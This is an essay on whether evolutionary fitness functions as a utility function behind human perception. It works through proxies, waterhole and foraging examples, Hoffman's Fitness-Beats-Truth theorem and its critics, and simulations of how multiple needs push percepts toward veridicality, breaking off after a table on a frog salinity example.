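# Is evolutionary fitness the utility function behind human perception? Fitness, hunger, partnering and what people value

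## Fitness, utility and perception: what the question asks

Evolutionary fitness is, roughly, the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome to describe what an agent pursues. Economists, biologists and philosophers have drawn parallels between the two since at least the 1970s, and some people who study perception have extended the parallel to the senses. They hold that what people see and taste, and which differences they can notice, depend on what mattered for their ancestors' reproduction. Yet people mostly seem to care about other things, such as food, partners, warmth and the good opinion of their neighbours, and few spend much time trying to have more descendants.

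Someone who eats a bowl of ice cream after a full dinner and later has sex using contraception acts on two evolved desires and gains no fitness from either. Evolution explains both desires well enough, since ancestors who liked sugar and fat were better fed and ancestors who liked sex had more children. But this person doesn't need the extra food, and the couple use contraception to avoid having a child. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives a similar example, listing chocolate and sex with birth control among the things people now seek whether or not they aid reproduction. Whether fitness could still be this person's "true" utility function depends on what "fitness" and "utility function" mean, and each term has more than one meaning.

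### Fitness

Most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition to reproduce, not as the number of offspring an organism actually has. If fitness were the actual number, the statement that the fittest leave the most offspring would be true by definition and explain nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* points out. An organism can be well equipped to reproduce and still be killed by lightning before it has any offspring, just as a fragile glass may never break.

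On this view, an organism's fitness is its expected reproductive success, which is the average of the numbers of offspring it might have, each weighted by its probability in that environment. An animal with an equal chance of leaving no offspring or four has a fitness of 2. On the simplest account, a trait's fitness is the average fitness of the organisms that have it.

Even this is a working definition, because averages leave out variation that matters over several generations. Suppose each member of one lineage leaves two offspring every year, while in another lineage the number alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over two years the steady lineage multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the fluctuating one by 1 × 3 = 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a series of attempts to correct the definition for such problems, and there is no obvious end to the corrections.

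Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, counts an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. If an animal helps its full sister and as a result has one fewer expected offspring while she has three more, its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, and a tendency to help in such cases can spread. Relatedness concerns only genes that vary within the population. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that people share a very large part of their DNA with chimpanzees, but that this does not make chimpanzees kin in this sense.

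### Utility, and what stands in for fitness

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that an agent's choices maximise the expected number. Someone who takes an apple over bread, bread over crackers, and an apple over crackers chooses as if apple = 3, bread = 2 and crackers = 1. The numbers 30, 7 and 1 would fit these choices equally well. Choices involving gambles narrow down the numbers. If the person is indifferent between bread for certain and an even chance of apple or crackers, the number for bread must be halfway between the other two. If the person took crackers over an apple but kept the other two preferences, no numbers would work, because the number for apple would have to be both higher and lower than the number for crackers.

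That definition doesn't require the numbers to exist anywhere in the person. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call this the representational notion of utility, in which a utility function only summarizes consistent choices. They defend a stronger notion, "substantive" utility, which is a quantity that brain activity encodes and that drives choice. They more tentatively discuss a third notion, which identifies this quantity with pleasure. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, likewise uses "preference" for a real internal state that represents the expected value of outcomes or actions. Such states need not be conscious, and Spurrett thinks some insects have them.

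"This person maximises fitness" could be a summary of the person's choices, which one could refute by finding enough choices that lower fitness. It could also be a claim about the brain, meaning that some neural quantity represents fitness and steers what the person does. A brain without such a quantity could still produce fit behaviour if the things it responded to were correlated closely enough with fitness.

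Those things are proxies. A proxy is something an organism wants or responds to that correlated with fitness in past environments. Sweetness is the standard example. A sweet taste usually meant sugar, sugar provided energy, energy improved the chance of surviving the winter, and survivors could have children. The connection between sweetness and fitness can fail at different steps. Spurrett notes that artificial sweeteners trigger the receptors that serve to detect digestible sugar, so food can taste sweet without containing any. Ice cream does contain sugar, but the value of that sugar has changed, as Yudkowsky argues in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Calories were scarce fifty thousand years ago and are now plentiful enough in rich countries to do harm, while our taste buds are the same.

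One could say that an organism's proxies, taken together, are its version of fitness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a similar view, describing an organism's instinctive values as its internal representation of the demands that selection imposes. It adds that this system of values never combines everything into a single number. If so, an organism could have an internal stand-in for fitness without having a utility function in the substantive sense.

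### A gauge with four levels and two percepts

Perception is relevant here because a perceptual system also has to treat some things as worth distinguishing and others as not. At its simplest, it maps each state of the world to an internal state, called a percept. If there are more states of the world than percepts, some of them must share a percept.

Suppose a waterhole has four equally likely levels, from 1 (nearly dry) to 4 (in flood), and an animal has only two percepts for them, red and green. The four levels can be sorted into two groups in seven ways. Each way discards some real difference between levels, and nothing about the water itself determines which difference should be discarded.

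A loss function can settle this by assigning a penalty to each kind of error. It is a utility function with the sign reversed, so the best outcome has the lowest number. Engineers who design compressed images and sound face the same problem. Their theory of it, rate-distortion theory, gives the smallest amount of information that will keep average error below a chosen limit. The theory takes the definition of error as an input. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that the choice of error measure reflects what a good reconstruction means for the application.

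Suppose first that the animal is penalized for inaccuracy. It guesses the water level from its percept, and the penalty is the square of its error. The best arrangement then groups levels 1 and 2 under red and levels 3 and 4 under green. The best guesses are 1.5 and 3.5, so every guess is off by half a level and the average squared error is 0.25.

Now suppose that fitness is what counts. The animal loses 4 units of fitness if it goes down to drink at level 1, where it gets stuck in mud, or at level 4, where the current is dangerous. It gains 6 units if it drinks at level 2 or 3. Staying away is worth 0 at every level. These numbers form a payoff function, which gives the fitness gained from each state of the world for a given organism, bodily state and kind of action. The animal sees only red or green and does whatever is best on average for that colour.

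| How the two percepts group the levels | Average squared error in guessing the level | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 / 3, 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 / 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2, 3 / 1, 4 | 1.25 | 3 |

The ranking reverses, and the most accurate gauge earns least, because both of its percepts mix a good level with a bad one. The gauge that lumps drought with flood earns as much as perfect knowledge would. That gauge is also less veridical, if "veridical" means that percepts preserve the order of the levels, because it shows one color for levels 1 and 4 and the other for levels 2 and 3, which lie between them.

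But this depends on the payoffs I chose. If the payoff for drinking were −4 at levels 1 and 2 and +6 at levels 3 and 4, grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 would be best on both counts. A fitness-based loss function can therefore favour accurate or inaccurate percepts.

Four percepts could eliminate perceptual errors, but finer distinctions require more processing. In the model of *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015), an organism's fitness falls as *D* + *R*/*β* rises, where *D* is the average penalty for perceptual errors, *R* is the information the system must process, and *β* sets how much accuracy matters relative to processing. Two equally likely percepts carry one bit, and four carry two. Put roughly into these terms, the gauge designed for accuracy has a total of 0.25 + 1/*β* with two percepts and 0 + 2/*β* with four, so the finer gauge is better only if *β* is above 4. With the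 flood-and-mud payoffs, two percepts already give the best possible result, so a second bit would add processing without any benefit.

### Proximate and ultimate explanation

So a loss function based on fitness could explain why an animal's percepts group things as they do, but this wouldn't mean that the animal has fitness as its aim. Biologists keep the two apart by distinguishing ultimate from proximate causes. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, all of them correct at once. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved genes that make it migrate in response to certain cues, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks them and stays. The days had grown short enough to make the warbler ready to fly. And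 a cold air mass came through that day. Mayr called the winter food shortage and the inherited disposition ultimate causes, and the day length and cold weather, which acted on the bird's physiology, proximate causes.

Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division, into four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it evolved. Biologists usually count the first two as proximate and the last two as ultimate. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, points out that these terms have come to mix up two contrasts, immediate causes against historical ones and mechanism against adaptive function, and recommends giving up "ultimate cause" altogether.

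The word "ultimate" can also mislead. In ordinary speech, what someone ultimately wants is what they want for its own sake, but an ultimate explanation in biology need not identify anything a person wants. Sugar helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, which explains why people like sweet things, but it does not follow that a person eating ice cream wants, deep down, to reproduce. Mayr also insisted that natural selection has no purpose, even though an individual's behaviour can have one.

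### Three readings

"Fitness is the true utility function behind human perception" can therefore mean at least three things.

The *selection reading* is a historical claim that perceptual systems spread or disappeared according to their effect on fitness. On this reading, fitness served as the loss function in the sense of the waterhole example, without anyone calculating it.

The *content reading* is about what percepts represent: the green percept means something like "worth drinking", not "level 2 or 3". The psychologist Donald Hoffman's interface theory is close to this reading. It holds that percepts guide useful action and need not resemble the world. Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) offer a theorem in support of the theory in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*.

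The *motive reading* is about people. It holds that fitness is what they themselves ultimately value or maximise.

These readings are independent, though they are easy to confuse. In the waterhole example with the second set of payoffs, high water is good and low water is bad. Selection would keep the gauge that separates high from low, and we could naturally say that green represents high water. The selection reading therefore holds there even if the content reading does not. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) takes this position about actual vision, arguing that animals need accurate internal models of the space around them, so that "fitness needs truth".

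The content reading looks more attractive with the first set of payoffs, but the mapping alone cannot establish it, because green goes with levels 2 and 3 exactly as reliably as it goes with water worth drinking. Distinguishing the two would require making the animal so thirsty that even the flooded hole is worth the risk, then checking whether level 4 looks green. If it does, the percept follows payoff. If the percept stays red and the animal drinks anyway, that suggests the percept follows the water level and a later process adjusts for thirst.

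Even if sweetness represents the fitness value of food, as the content reading holds, the motive reading can still be false. The person with the ice cream wants the sweetness, and may have no thought of descendants, conscious or unconscious. Spurrett makes the general point that an organism need not represent the overall goal we ascribe to it, such as reproductive success. Even a match between desires and fitness would not establish the motive reading. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, separates the claim that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order from the claim that they play the same role in their respective sciences. A person whose tastes ranked every meal by its effect on fitness would satisfy the ranking claim, but might still choose meals for their taste.

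The motive reading can also be true on its own. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes hypothetical agents who care only about inclusive fitness and who eat because they have worked out that they need food to reproduce. Such agents could do very well with eyes that simply showed them where things were, and the content reading would then be false of them. If an engineer had just built them, eyes included, the selection reading would be false too.

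## The argument that perception is tuned to fitness and not to truth

Many vision scientists think that natural selection has made perception accurate. David Marr wrote in his 1982 book *Vision* that visual systems have evolved towards representing "progressively more objective aspects of the visual world". Stephen Palmer argues in his textbook that vision is useful because it is so accurate. Geisler and Diehl wrote in 2003 that estimates nearer the truth generally have more utility than estimates far from it. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* quotes all three as examples of the standard view. The reasoning is that an animal that sees the edge of a cliff where it is will probably survive longer than one that sees it a metre too far away.

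Researchers usually model this view with Bayes' rule. The image on the retina is flat, and many different scenes could produce it. A shaded disc might be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. In the model, the visual system takes the probability that each scene would produce the image and multiplies it by how probable the scene was to begin with. Light mostly comes from above, so the bump gets the larger product. The products, scaled to add up to one, are the posterior probabilities of the scenes. In a common version of the model, people see the scene with the highest posterior probability.

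### From payoffs to icons

Hoffman's argument starts from the premise, which his opponents share, that perceptual systems evolved by natural selection and that selection favours whatever raises fitness. Hoffman and Singh (2012) add that fitness depends not only on the world but also on the organism, its state and the type of action, so the same food is worth more before dinner than after.

The argument also assumes that payoff functions often don't follow the structure of the world. Animals have to keep water, salt and oxygen within limits, so the payoff for each rises and then falls as the quantity grows. Hoffman and his co-authors expect payoffs of this shape to be common. The last premise is that percepts that follow payoffs will outcompete percepts that follow the world's structure wherever payoffs and structure differ, as they did in the waterhole example.

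From this Hoffman concludes that perception is an interface. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare it to a computer desktop in *The interface theory of perception*. A file's icon may be blue and sit in the corner of the screen, but the file itself has neither that colour nor that position. The icon is useful because it lets the user open or delete the file without knowing anything about circuits. Dragging the wrong icon to the bin can still destroy a week's work. Similarly, according to *Objects of consciousness*, we must take our perceptions seriously, but that doesn't mean we must take them literally.

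In the waterhole example, the animal's gauge scrambled the order of the water levels, but there was still a waterhole with water in it. Interface theory goes much further by treating physical objects as icons too, and space and time as the desktop on which they appear.

### The 2010 games

The early support for the argument came from simulated competitions. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, sorted perceptual strategies by how much of the world's structure they preserve. A naive realist strategy copies all of it. A critical realist strategy can leave things out and use its own labels, but the relations among percepts have to match relations in the world. If green ranks above red, for instance, every quantity that looks green must exceed every quantity that looks red. An interface strategy doesn't have to meet this condition. (Strictly speaking,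 the interface class includes the other two, because a mapping that is free to ignore the world's structure may also happen to preserve it.)

In the simplest game, two animals choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" animal sees the exact amounts and takes the best territory available. A "simple" animal sees green if the amount is above some threshold and red if it isn't, and picks a green territory at random when there is one. Seeing more takes more time and energy. The simple animal therefore chooses first, and each animal loses some of its gains for every bit of information it uses, about 20 bits for truth and 3 for simple. Strategies with larger net gains make up a larger share of the next generation.

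One bit of information per territory is enough for a simple animal to choose well. By the paper's formulas, the best threshold is about 58, and a simple animal with that threshold gets about 70 units on average when it chooses first. The best of three territories contains 75.5 units on average, so perfect knowledge could add less than 6 units to a first choice. It isn't surprising that the simple animals often drive the truth animals to extinction when gathering information reduces an animal's payoff.

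The simple animal is still a critical realist, since green always means more food than red. To test an interface strategy, Mark and colleagues switched to a payoff that peaks at 50 units and falls off on both sides. Three kinds of animal now compete. An exact perceiver sees all 100 quantities. An ordered perceiver has one colour each for low, middle and high quantities. A payoff-tuned perceiver also has three colours, but it can use one colour for separate bands. It has one for quantities near 50, another for the moderately good quantities on either side, and a third for the poor quantities at both ends.

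| Cost of information to the exact perceiver | Exact perceiver | Ordered colours | Payoff-tuned colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| 10% of its average payoff | 58.0 | 58.7 | 61.4 |

These are average payoffs against a payoff-tuned opponent, and the ranking is the same against the other two. When information is free, the exact perceiver wins. It loses its lead when information uses up a little over 4% of its payoff, or about 0.5% in a version with thirty resources in each territory. So these games show that seeing the truth can use up more payoff than it adds, but not that it is harmful in itself.

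Comparing the two three-colour animals gives better evidence for Hoffman, because the payoff-tuned one wins even when gathering information carries no penalty. The ordered perceiver can recognise the best quantities, but its "low" and "high" colours each mix moderately good territories with poor ones. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, objects that a later simulation by Hoffman's group was rigged. Each player had four colours, and the realist players' boundaries split the best quantities between two of them, which an odd number of colours would have avoided. The objection seems fair for that simulation, but in the 2010 game the ordered perceiver lost even with three colours and the best boundaries for it.

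Mark and colleagues claimed only that natural selection *can* drive truth to extinction, and they listed several simplifications, including that the environment in their games never changes and the animals never learn. The unchanging environment may matter quite a lot, because Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, add environmental change to a model of this kind and find that partly accurate perception wins.

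### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Hoffman's group later moved from simulations to a theorem, which makes a stronger claim and does not rely on the cost of information. The word "truth" also changes its meaning. In the 2010 games the truth animal saw exactly what was there. In the theorem, both animals have the same limited senses, the same posterior probabilities and the same knowledge of what each state of the world is worth. They differ only in how they choose:

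- **Truth** finds the most probable state of the world for each percept on offer, looks up the fitness of that state, and chooses the percept for which this number is highest.
- **Fitness-only** multiplies the fitness of every possible state by its posterior probability, adds these up for each percept, and chooses the percept with the highest total.

*Fitness Beats Truth* illustrates the difference with three foods and two stimuli. Food 1 is excellent but rare, with a prior probability of 1/7 and a value of 20 units of fitness. Foods 2 and 3 each have a prior probability of 3/7 and are worth 4 and 3 units. Foods 1, 2 and 3 produce the first stimulus with probabilities 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4, and otherwise produce the second.

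The overall probability of the first stimulus is (1/7 × 1/4) + (3/7 × 3/4) + (3/7 × 1/4) = 13/28. The term for food 2 is 9/28, so the posterior probability that the first stimulus comes from food 2 is 9/13. The same calculation gives the other posteriors.

| | Fitness | Probability given stimulus 1 | Probability given stimulus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Food 2 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
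| Food 3 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

A Truth animal takes stimulus 1 to be food 2, worth 4, and stimulus 2 to be food 3, worth 3, so it chooses stimulus 1. The average fitness from that choice is (1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3) = 5. A Fitness-only animal works out that the average fitness from stimulus 2 is (1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6 and chooses that, so in this example the Truth animal always makes the worse choice.

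The theorem generalises from this and gives a lower bound on the probability, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth. The bound is (|*X*| − 3)/(|*X*| − 1), where |*X*| is the number of percepts. A strategy dominates in this sense if it eventually takes over the whole population. With ten percepts the bound is 7/9, or about 78%, and with a hundred it is about 98%. The result holds for very large populations, and for large finite ones in which selection is weak.

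### What the Truth animal gets wrong

The Truth animal loses because it throws information away. It calculates that stimulus 2 has a one-in-five chance of being the excellent food, then acts as if the chance were zero. Someone who is 80% sure that a mushroom is edible, and eats it because that is the most probable state, makes the same mistake.

The Fitness-only animal also needs information about the true state of the world. To get 6.6, it needs the posterior probability of each food, so it must know how common the foods are and how often each produces each stimulus. It never settles on one state, but it uses the probabilities of all of them, although *Fitness Beats Truth* describes it as making no attempt to estimate the true state. This is ordinary expected-utility choice, with fitness as the utility function. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* similarly describes the difference between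 the strategies as the difference between finding the peak of a probability distribution and averaging over it.

A realist about perception can therefore accept the result. If the visual system estimates the world as well as it can and passes all its uncertainty to the process that makes decisions, the animal will make the same choices as Fitness-only. The theorem counts against models in which perception produces a single best guess and the decision uses only that guess. Even in those models, the guess often leads to the same choice. If the excellent food in the example were worth less than 7 instead of 20, both animals would choose stimulus 1.

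When Fitness-only picks first, it also cannot score lower than Truth, because the theorem defines Fitness-only as the choice with the highest expected fitness and then scores both animals by expected fitness. Beyond this, the theorem estimates how often the two choices differ, but the proof of that estimate has a problem.

The 2017 manuscript of *Fitness Beats Truth* estimates the probability that the two animals have the same favourite percept. With *n* percepts, there are *n* ways for this to happen. The manuscript divides *n* by *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the number of ways to pair up the percepts, and gets 2/(*n* − 1). But *n*(*n* − 1)/2 counts only pairs of different percepts, so it excludes the *n* cases in the numerator. With two percepts, the formula gives a probability of 2. If each animal's favourite were an independent and uniform choice among the percepts, the probability would be 1/*n*.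 *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* (2025) still cites the bound in its original form.

Correcting the count helps Hoffman, since (*n* − 1)/*n* is higher than (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). The assumption of independence is the more serious problem. Both animals use the same posteriors and payoffs, and the most probable state, the only one Truth uses, is also part of the average that Fitness-only computes. If each percept could come from only one state of the world, the average would be the fitness of that state, and the two animals would agree every time, however many percepts there were. They can disagree only if a percept could come from several states, and how often they do depends on the probabilities and payoffs of those other states, not on the number of percepts alone.

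### Payoff functions drawn at random

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) presents a companion result, which is meant to show that payoff functions hardly ever preserve the structure of the world. The paper counts a percept as veridical if the mapping from world to percept preserves structure, as loudness does when a stronger sound always seems louder. It argues that selection favours such percepts only if the payoff function preserves the same structure. For order, this means that the payoff must either never fall or never rise as the quantity increases.

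Prakash and colleagues then count how many payoff functions preserve order. With *n* states of the world and *m* possible payoffs, there are *mⁿ* payoff functions, because each state can have any of the *m* payoffs. They exclude the functions in which no state earns the top payoff, because they argue that no strategy could do well with them. This leaves *mⁿ* − (*m* − 1)*ⁿ* functions. With four states and four payoffs, just over a fifth of these preserve order. With ten of each, about one in 67,000 does, and the share goes to zero as the numbers grow. They also prove similar results for three other kinds of structure, which correspond to rearranging objects, to rotating or shifting them, and to the probabilities of events.

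Supporters have drawn very strong conclusions from this. According to *Interfacing consciousness* (2024), when someone sees an apple, the probability that there really is an apple there, however one observes it, is almost certainly zero.

All these figures come from treating every payoff function as equally likely. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the standard unbiased choice and think that anyone who prefers another has to explain why natural selection would require it. But a randomly drawn payoff function might make four litres of water ideal, five fatal, six mediocre and seven ideal again, because the payoff for each amount is unrelated to the payoff for the next. In real bodies a small change in amount usually has only a small effect, which seems a sufficient reason to prefer a different assumption.

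Equal counting also conflicts with the argument's own examples, in which payoffs for water and oxygen rise to a peak and then fall. With ten states and ten payoffs, fewer than one in a thousand functions have a single peak, even counting those that only rise or only fall. By this method, the single-peaked functions that Hoffman expects everywhere in biology should hardly ever occur.

One could reply to the theorems that a payoff function may nearly preserve a structure, so that selection produces nearly veridical perception. Prakash and colleagues answer that the same function will be just as close to preserving countless structures that the world doesn't have. They may be right, but an animal that perceives amounts of water in the correct order, except among the largest amounts, can still make good use of that order.

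The models also cover a narrow range of tasks. In the theorem, an animal only has to pick a territory. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* argues that short cuts are good enough for simple choices like this, but not for controlling limbs, where a long series of graded movements all depend on the same geometry. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, gives a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's result. As Allan summarises them, the result holds when an organism has one source of information, but truthful signals promote fitness when it has to combine two independent sources to judge what something is worth. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, treats the Fitness-Beats-Truth result as the special case in which an animal has only one task.

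### Does the argument refute itself?

Biologists learned from observation that too much oxygen is harmful. It is hard to see how Hoffman can rely on their observations if we can learn nothing about the structure of the world from perception. Allan puts the objection as three claims that can't all be true: perception supports the theory of evolution, perception evolved by natural selection, and natural selection drives true perceptions to extinction. The cognitive scientist Hummel makes a similar complaint about interface theory, quoted in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*: "if it is true, then we can never know it".

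Hoffman and his co-authors replied to Hummel that the theory makes falsifiable predictions. This reply is weak, because people would have to use their senses to check the predictions. They have also suggested that our abilities in logic and mathematics might be reliable even if our senses are not. Allan objects that the simulations are about organisms competing for resources, and correct arithmetic won't help if organisms and resources don't exist.

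The most interesting reply appeals to "Universal Darwinism", the view that evolution has an abstract core of variation, selection and retention, which can be described without assuming anything about DNA, organisms or physical resources. Prakash and colleagues say that their argument needs only this core. If so, someone could accept the argument without trusting any particular biological observation. Bagwell (2023) argues in *Debunking interface theory* that the appeal to Universal Darwinism leads to a fatal dilemma.

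The random payoff functions do seem to create a difficulty. The abstract core of the argument contains no information about what payoffs are like. If Hoffman keeps the biological facts about water and oxygen, he has evidence that some payoff functions have humps, but he has to trust the observations behind those facts. If he gives the facts up, his only support for the claim that payoffs rarely follow the world's structure is the decision to count every function equally.

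The objection works only against the claim that all perception is non-veridical. It doesn't affect the more modest claim of 2010, because one can trust perception in general, use it to study frogs or people, and find that some of their percepts group things by payoff.

### Which reading the theorem supports

The theorem fits the selection reading, that fitness decided which perceptual systems survived, because it assumes that reading from the start. An evolutionary game is set up so that strategies that earn more fitness take over. Few critics would object to this. Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* harshly criticizes interface theory but calls the role of evolution in human perception undoubtedly true and not particularly novel.

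The theorem gives much less support to the content reading, on which percepts represent fitness value. The Truth animal and the Fitness-only animal have the same percepts. Stimulus 2 carries the same information for both, and they differ only in how they use it, so the theorem compares ways of making decisions rather than ways of seeing. The 2010 games are more relevant because the animals in them have different percepts.

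The philosopher Jonathan Cohen interprets those games differently. His objection, which he returned to in Leiter Reports' *Evolution does not select for veridical perception* (2019), is that they match animals that represent payoffs accurately against animals that represent resources accurately. If so, the winner's percepts are veridical too, but about payoffs. Hoffman replies in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) that percepts are solutions merely good enough to beat the competition, and are veridical about neither the world nor payoffs. But *Objects of consciousness*, which Hoffman wrote with Prakash, grants that our perceptual icons give us genuine information about fitness, and that one can consider fitness an aspect of objective reality. It is hard to say how far this is from Cohen's view.

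Prakash and colleagues also argue that one can call a percept non-veridical without knowing what it represents. They point out that an error-correcting code can detect a garbled message whatever the message means. But such a code works because sender and receiver have agreed in advance which messages are valid, and what would count as a valid message is exactly what is in dispute for percepts. As with the green percept at the waterhole, the games don't determine whether the payoff-tuned animal's best colour means "close to 50 units" or "excellent".

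The argument gives no support to the motive reading, on which fitness is what people themselves ultimately value. The Fitness-only animal calculates expected fitness by assumption, but it only has to choose stimulus 2 to get its 6.6. An animal that liked stimulus 2 better, as people like sweet things, would get just as much.

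## How hunger, mating and other needs split fitness into many payoff functions

A steak offers a lot of fitness to a hungry tiger looking for food, but none to a well-fed tiger looking for a mate or to a cow in any condition. Hoffman and Singh give this example in *Computational evolutionary perception* (2012) and write fitness as a function *f*(*w*, *o*, *s*, *a*) of the state of the world, the organism, its bodily state and the kind of action it is taking.

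Once the organism, its state and its action are fixed, fitness depends only on the world, which gives a payoff function like the waterhole animal's. A hungry tiger that is eating has one payoff function, and a sated tiger that is mating has another. A tiger with three bodily states and four kinds of action would have twelve. The 2010 games and the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem gave each animal only one.

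This simplification matters because a percept that suits one payoff function can be useless for another. Imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in water of medium salinity. If the frog only had to choose where to lay, it could manage with one percept for medium water and another for water that is either fresh or salty. But suppose it also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. When the frog is hungry, it can't use these percepts to tell a good feeding pool from a very salty one. If it instead had one percept for fresh water and another for everything else, it could find food but couldn't tell medium water from salty water when it needed to lay its eggs.

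Hoffman and Singh considered what would happen if one set of percepts had to serve more and more payoff functions. They suspected that the percepts would become a compromise among the functions, like a regression line that passes as close as possible to a scatter of points, and would not become more truthful. They saw no reason why the best compromise should match the world, but they left the question open until someone had modeled it.

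### Too little or too much

Some needs require two payoff functions even when the animal has only one thing to keep in balance. According to Dalla Riva, the perception researcher Barton Anderson made this point in 2015 using Hoffman's humped payoff curve for salt. An animal that perceives only how good or bad its salt level is can tell that something is wrong, but not whether it needs more salt or less. Anderson concluded that percepts should follow quantities rather than payoffs.

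Suppose an animal's salt level is equally likely to be too low or too high. It can eat salt or drink water, gaining 2 units of fitness if it chooses correctly and losing 2 if it doesn't. If both conditions produce the same percept, the animal has to guess and gains nothing on average. If they produce different percepts, it can choose correctly and gain 2 every time. So its percepts should distinguish low from high even though it should dislike both equally. On this argument, what an animal perceives has to differ from how much it values what it perceives.

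In Hoffman's terms, the curve with a hump gives the fitness of *being* at each salt level. But the animal has to choose an action, and as the salt level rises, the payoff for eating salt falls and the payoff for drinking water rises. Neither payoff function has a hump, so percepts tuned to both would distinguish low salt from high. Anderson's case therefore counts against using a single curve, not against the idea that fitness shapes perception. It also applies only where the animal can correct the imbalance. A frog can't change the salinity of a pool, and if it can only accept or reject the pool, it doesn't matter whether the water is too salty or not salty enough.

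### From one payoff function to two thousand

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to test the effect of many needs. The simulated world contained 11 amounts of a resource, and each of 1,000 agents saw every amount as either red or green. The agents started with random colourings.

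In each generation, every agent made 100 choices. For each choice, it saw between 2 and 11 of the amounts and knew which payoff function applied. It worked out which colour was worth more on average under that function and took something of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs left more offspring on average. The offspring inherited the colouring, except that each of the 11 colours had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping. An agent could act differently under different payoff functions, but its colouring was fixed for life.

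Berke and colleagues counted a colouring as veridical if it preserved order, with all the red amounts on one side of all the green ones. Six reds followed by five greens would count, but three reds, five greens and three more reds would not. About 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings qualify. The payoff functions were smooth curves with randomly placed peaks, and the researchers threw out any that only rose or only fell, because those automatically favour veridical colourings. They ran each condition 1,000 times for 1,500 generations.

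| Number of payoff functions | Runs in which the most common colouring was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, the result agrees with Hoffman's. Most of the 8% preserved order only because the best amounts happened to lie towards one end of the range, so a colouring tuned to payoff was also ordered. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents in the final generation divided the range of 11 amounts as evenly as possible, into five and six. In another 11%, the colouring was ordered except for a single amount at one end.

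Two tasks can be enough to make an animal's percepts veridical if their payoff functions differ enough. The table suggests that hundreds are needed because payoff functions drawn at random are often much alike, and an animal gains little from a second task that resembles the first. Berke and colleagues ran further simulations with only two payoff functions and varied how much these overlapped. When the two were almost identical, 10% of runs ended with a veridical colouring. The figure rose to 91% with an overlap of about one half, and to 100% with an overlap of about one tenth. Less overlap helps because, when one payoff peaks among small amounts and the other among large ones, a single boundary between small and large amounts serves both.

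Berke and colleagues conclude that people, who have a vast number of goals, probably perceive the world as it is. I don't think the simulations support that much. The typical winner can only tell the lower half of a resource's range from the upper half. This counts as veridical because it preserves order, the same test Hoffman's group used, but it leaves out most of the information about the resource.

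The result also depends on neighbouring amounts having similar payoffs, which is a realistic assumption. Berke and colleagues expect that if payoffs varied erratically from one amount to the next, selection would not favour any colouring over another. The simulations would therefore not persuade someone who counts all payoff functions equally, as Prakash and colleagues did.

### Which differences are worth a percept

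Dalla Riva gives a theorem about which distinctions a set of tasks will preserve, something simulations cannot show exactly. The frog example shows how it works. Suppose a pool's salinity is equally likely to be low, medium or high. The payoffs for these levels are 0, 1 and 0 for laying eggs, and 1, 0 and 0 for finding food. The frog faces each task half the time. It has to estimate a pool's payoff for the current task from its percept, and the penalty is the square of its error.

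If low and high share a percept, the frog makes no errors about eggs, because both are worth 0. For food, one is worth 1 and the other 0, so the frog's best guess is ½ and the squared error is ¼. Two thirds of pools are low or high, so the average squared error for food is ⅔ × ¼ = 1/6. Averaging this with the zero for eggs gives 1/12.

The loss from merging two salinities can be calculated more quickly from what Dalla Riva calls the task distance between them, which is the squared difference in their payoffs, averaged over the tasks. With three equally likely salinities, the loss from merging two is one sixth of their task distance.

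| Salinities that share a percept | Squared difference for eggs | Squared difference for food | Task distance | Cost of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Medium and high | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Low and medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

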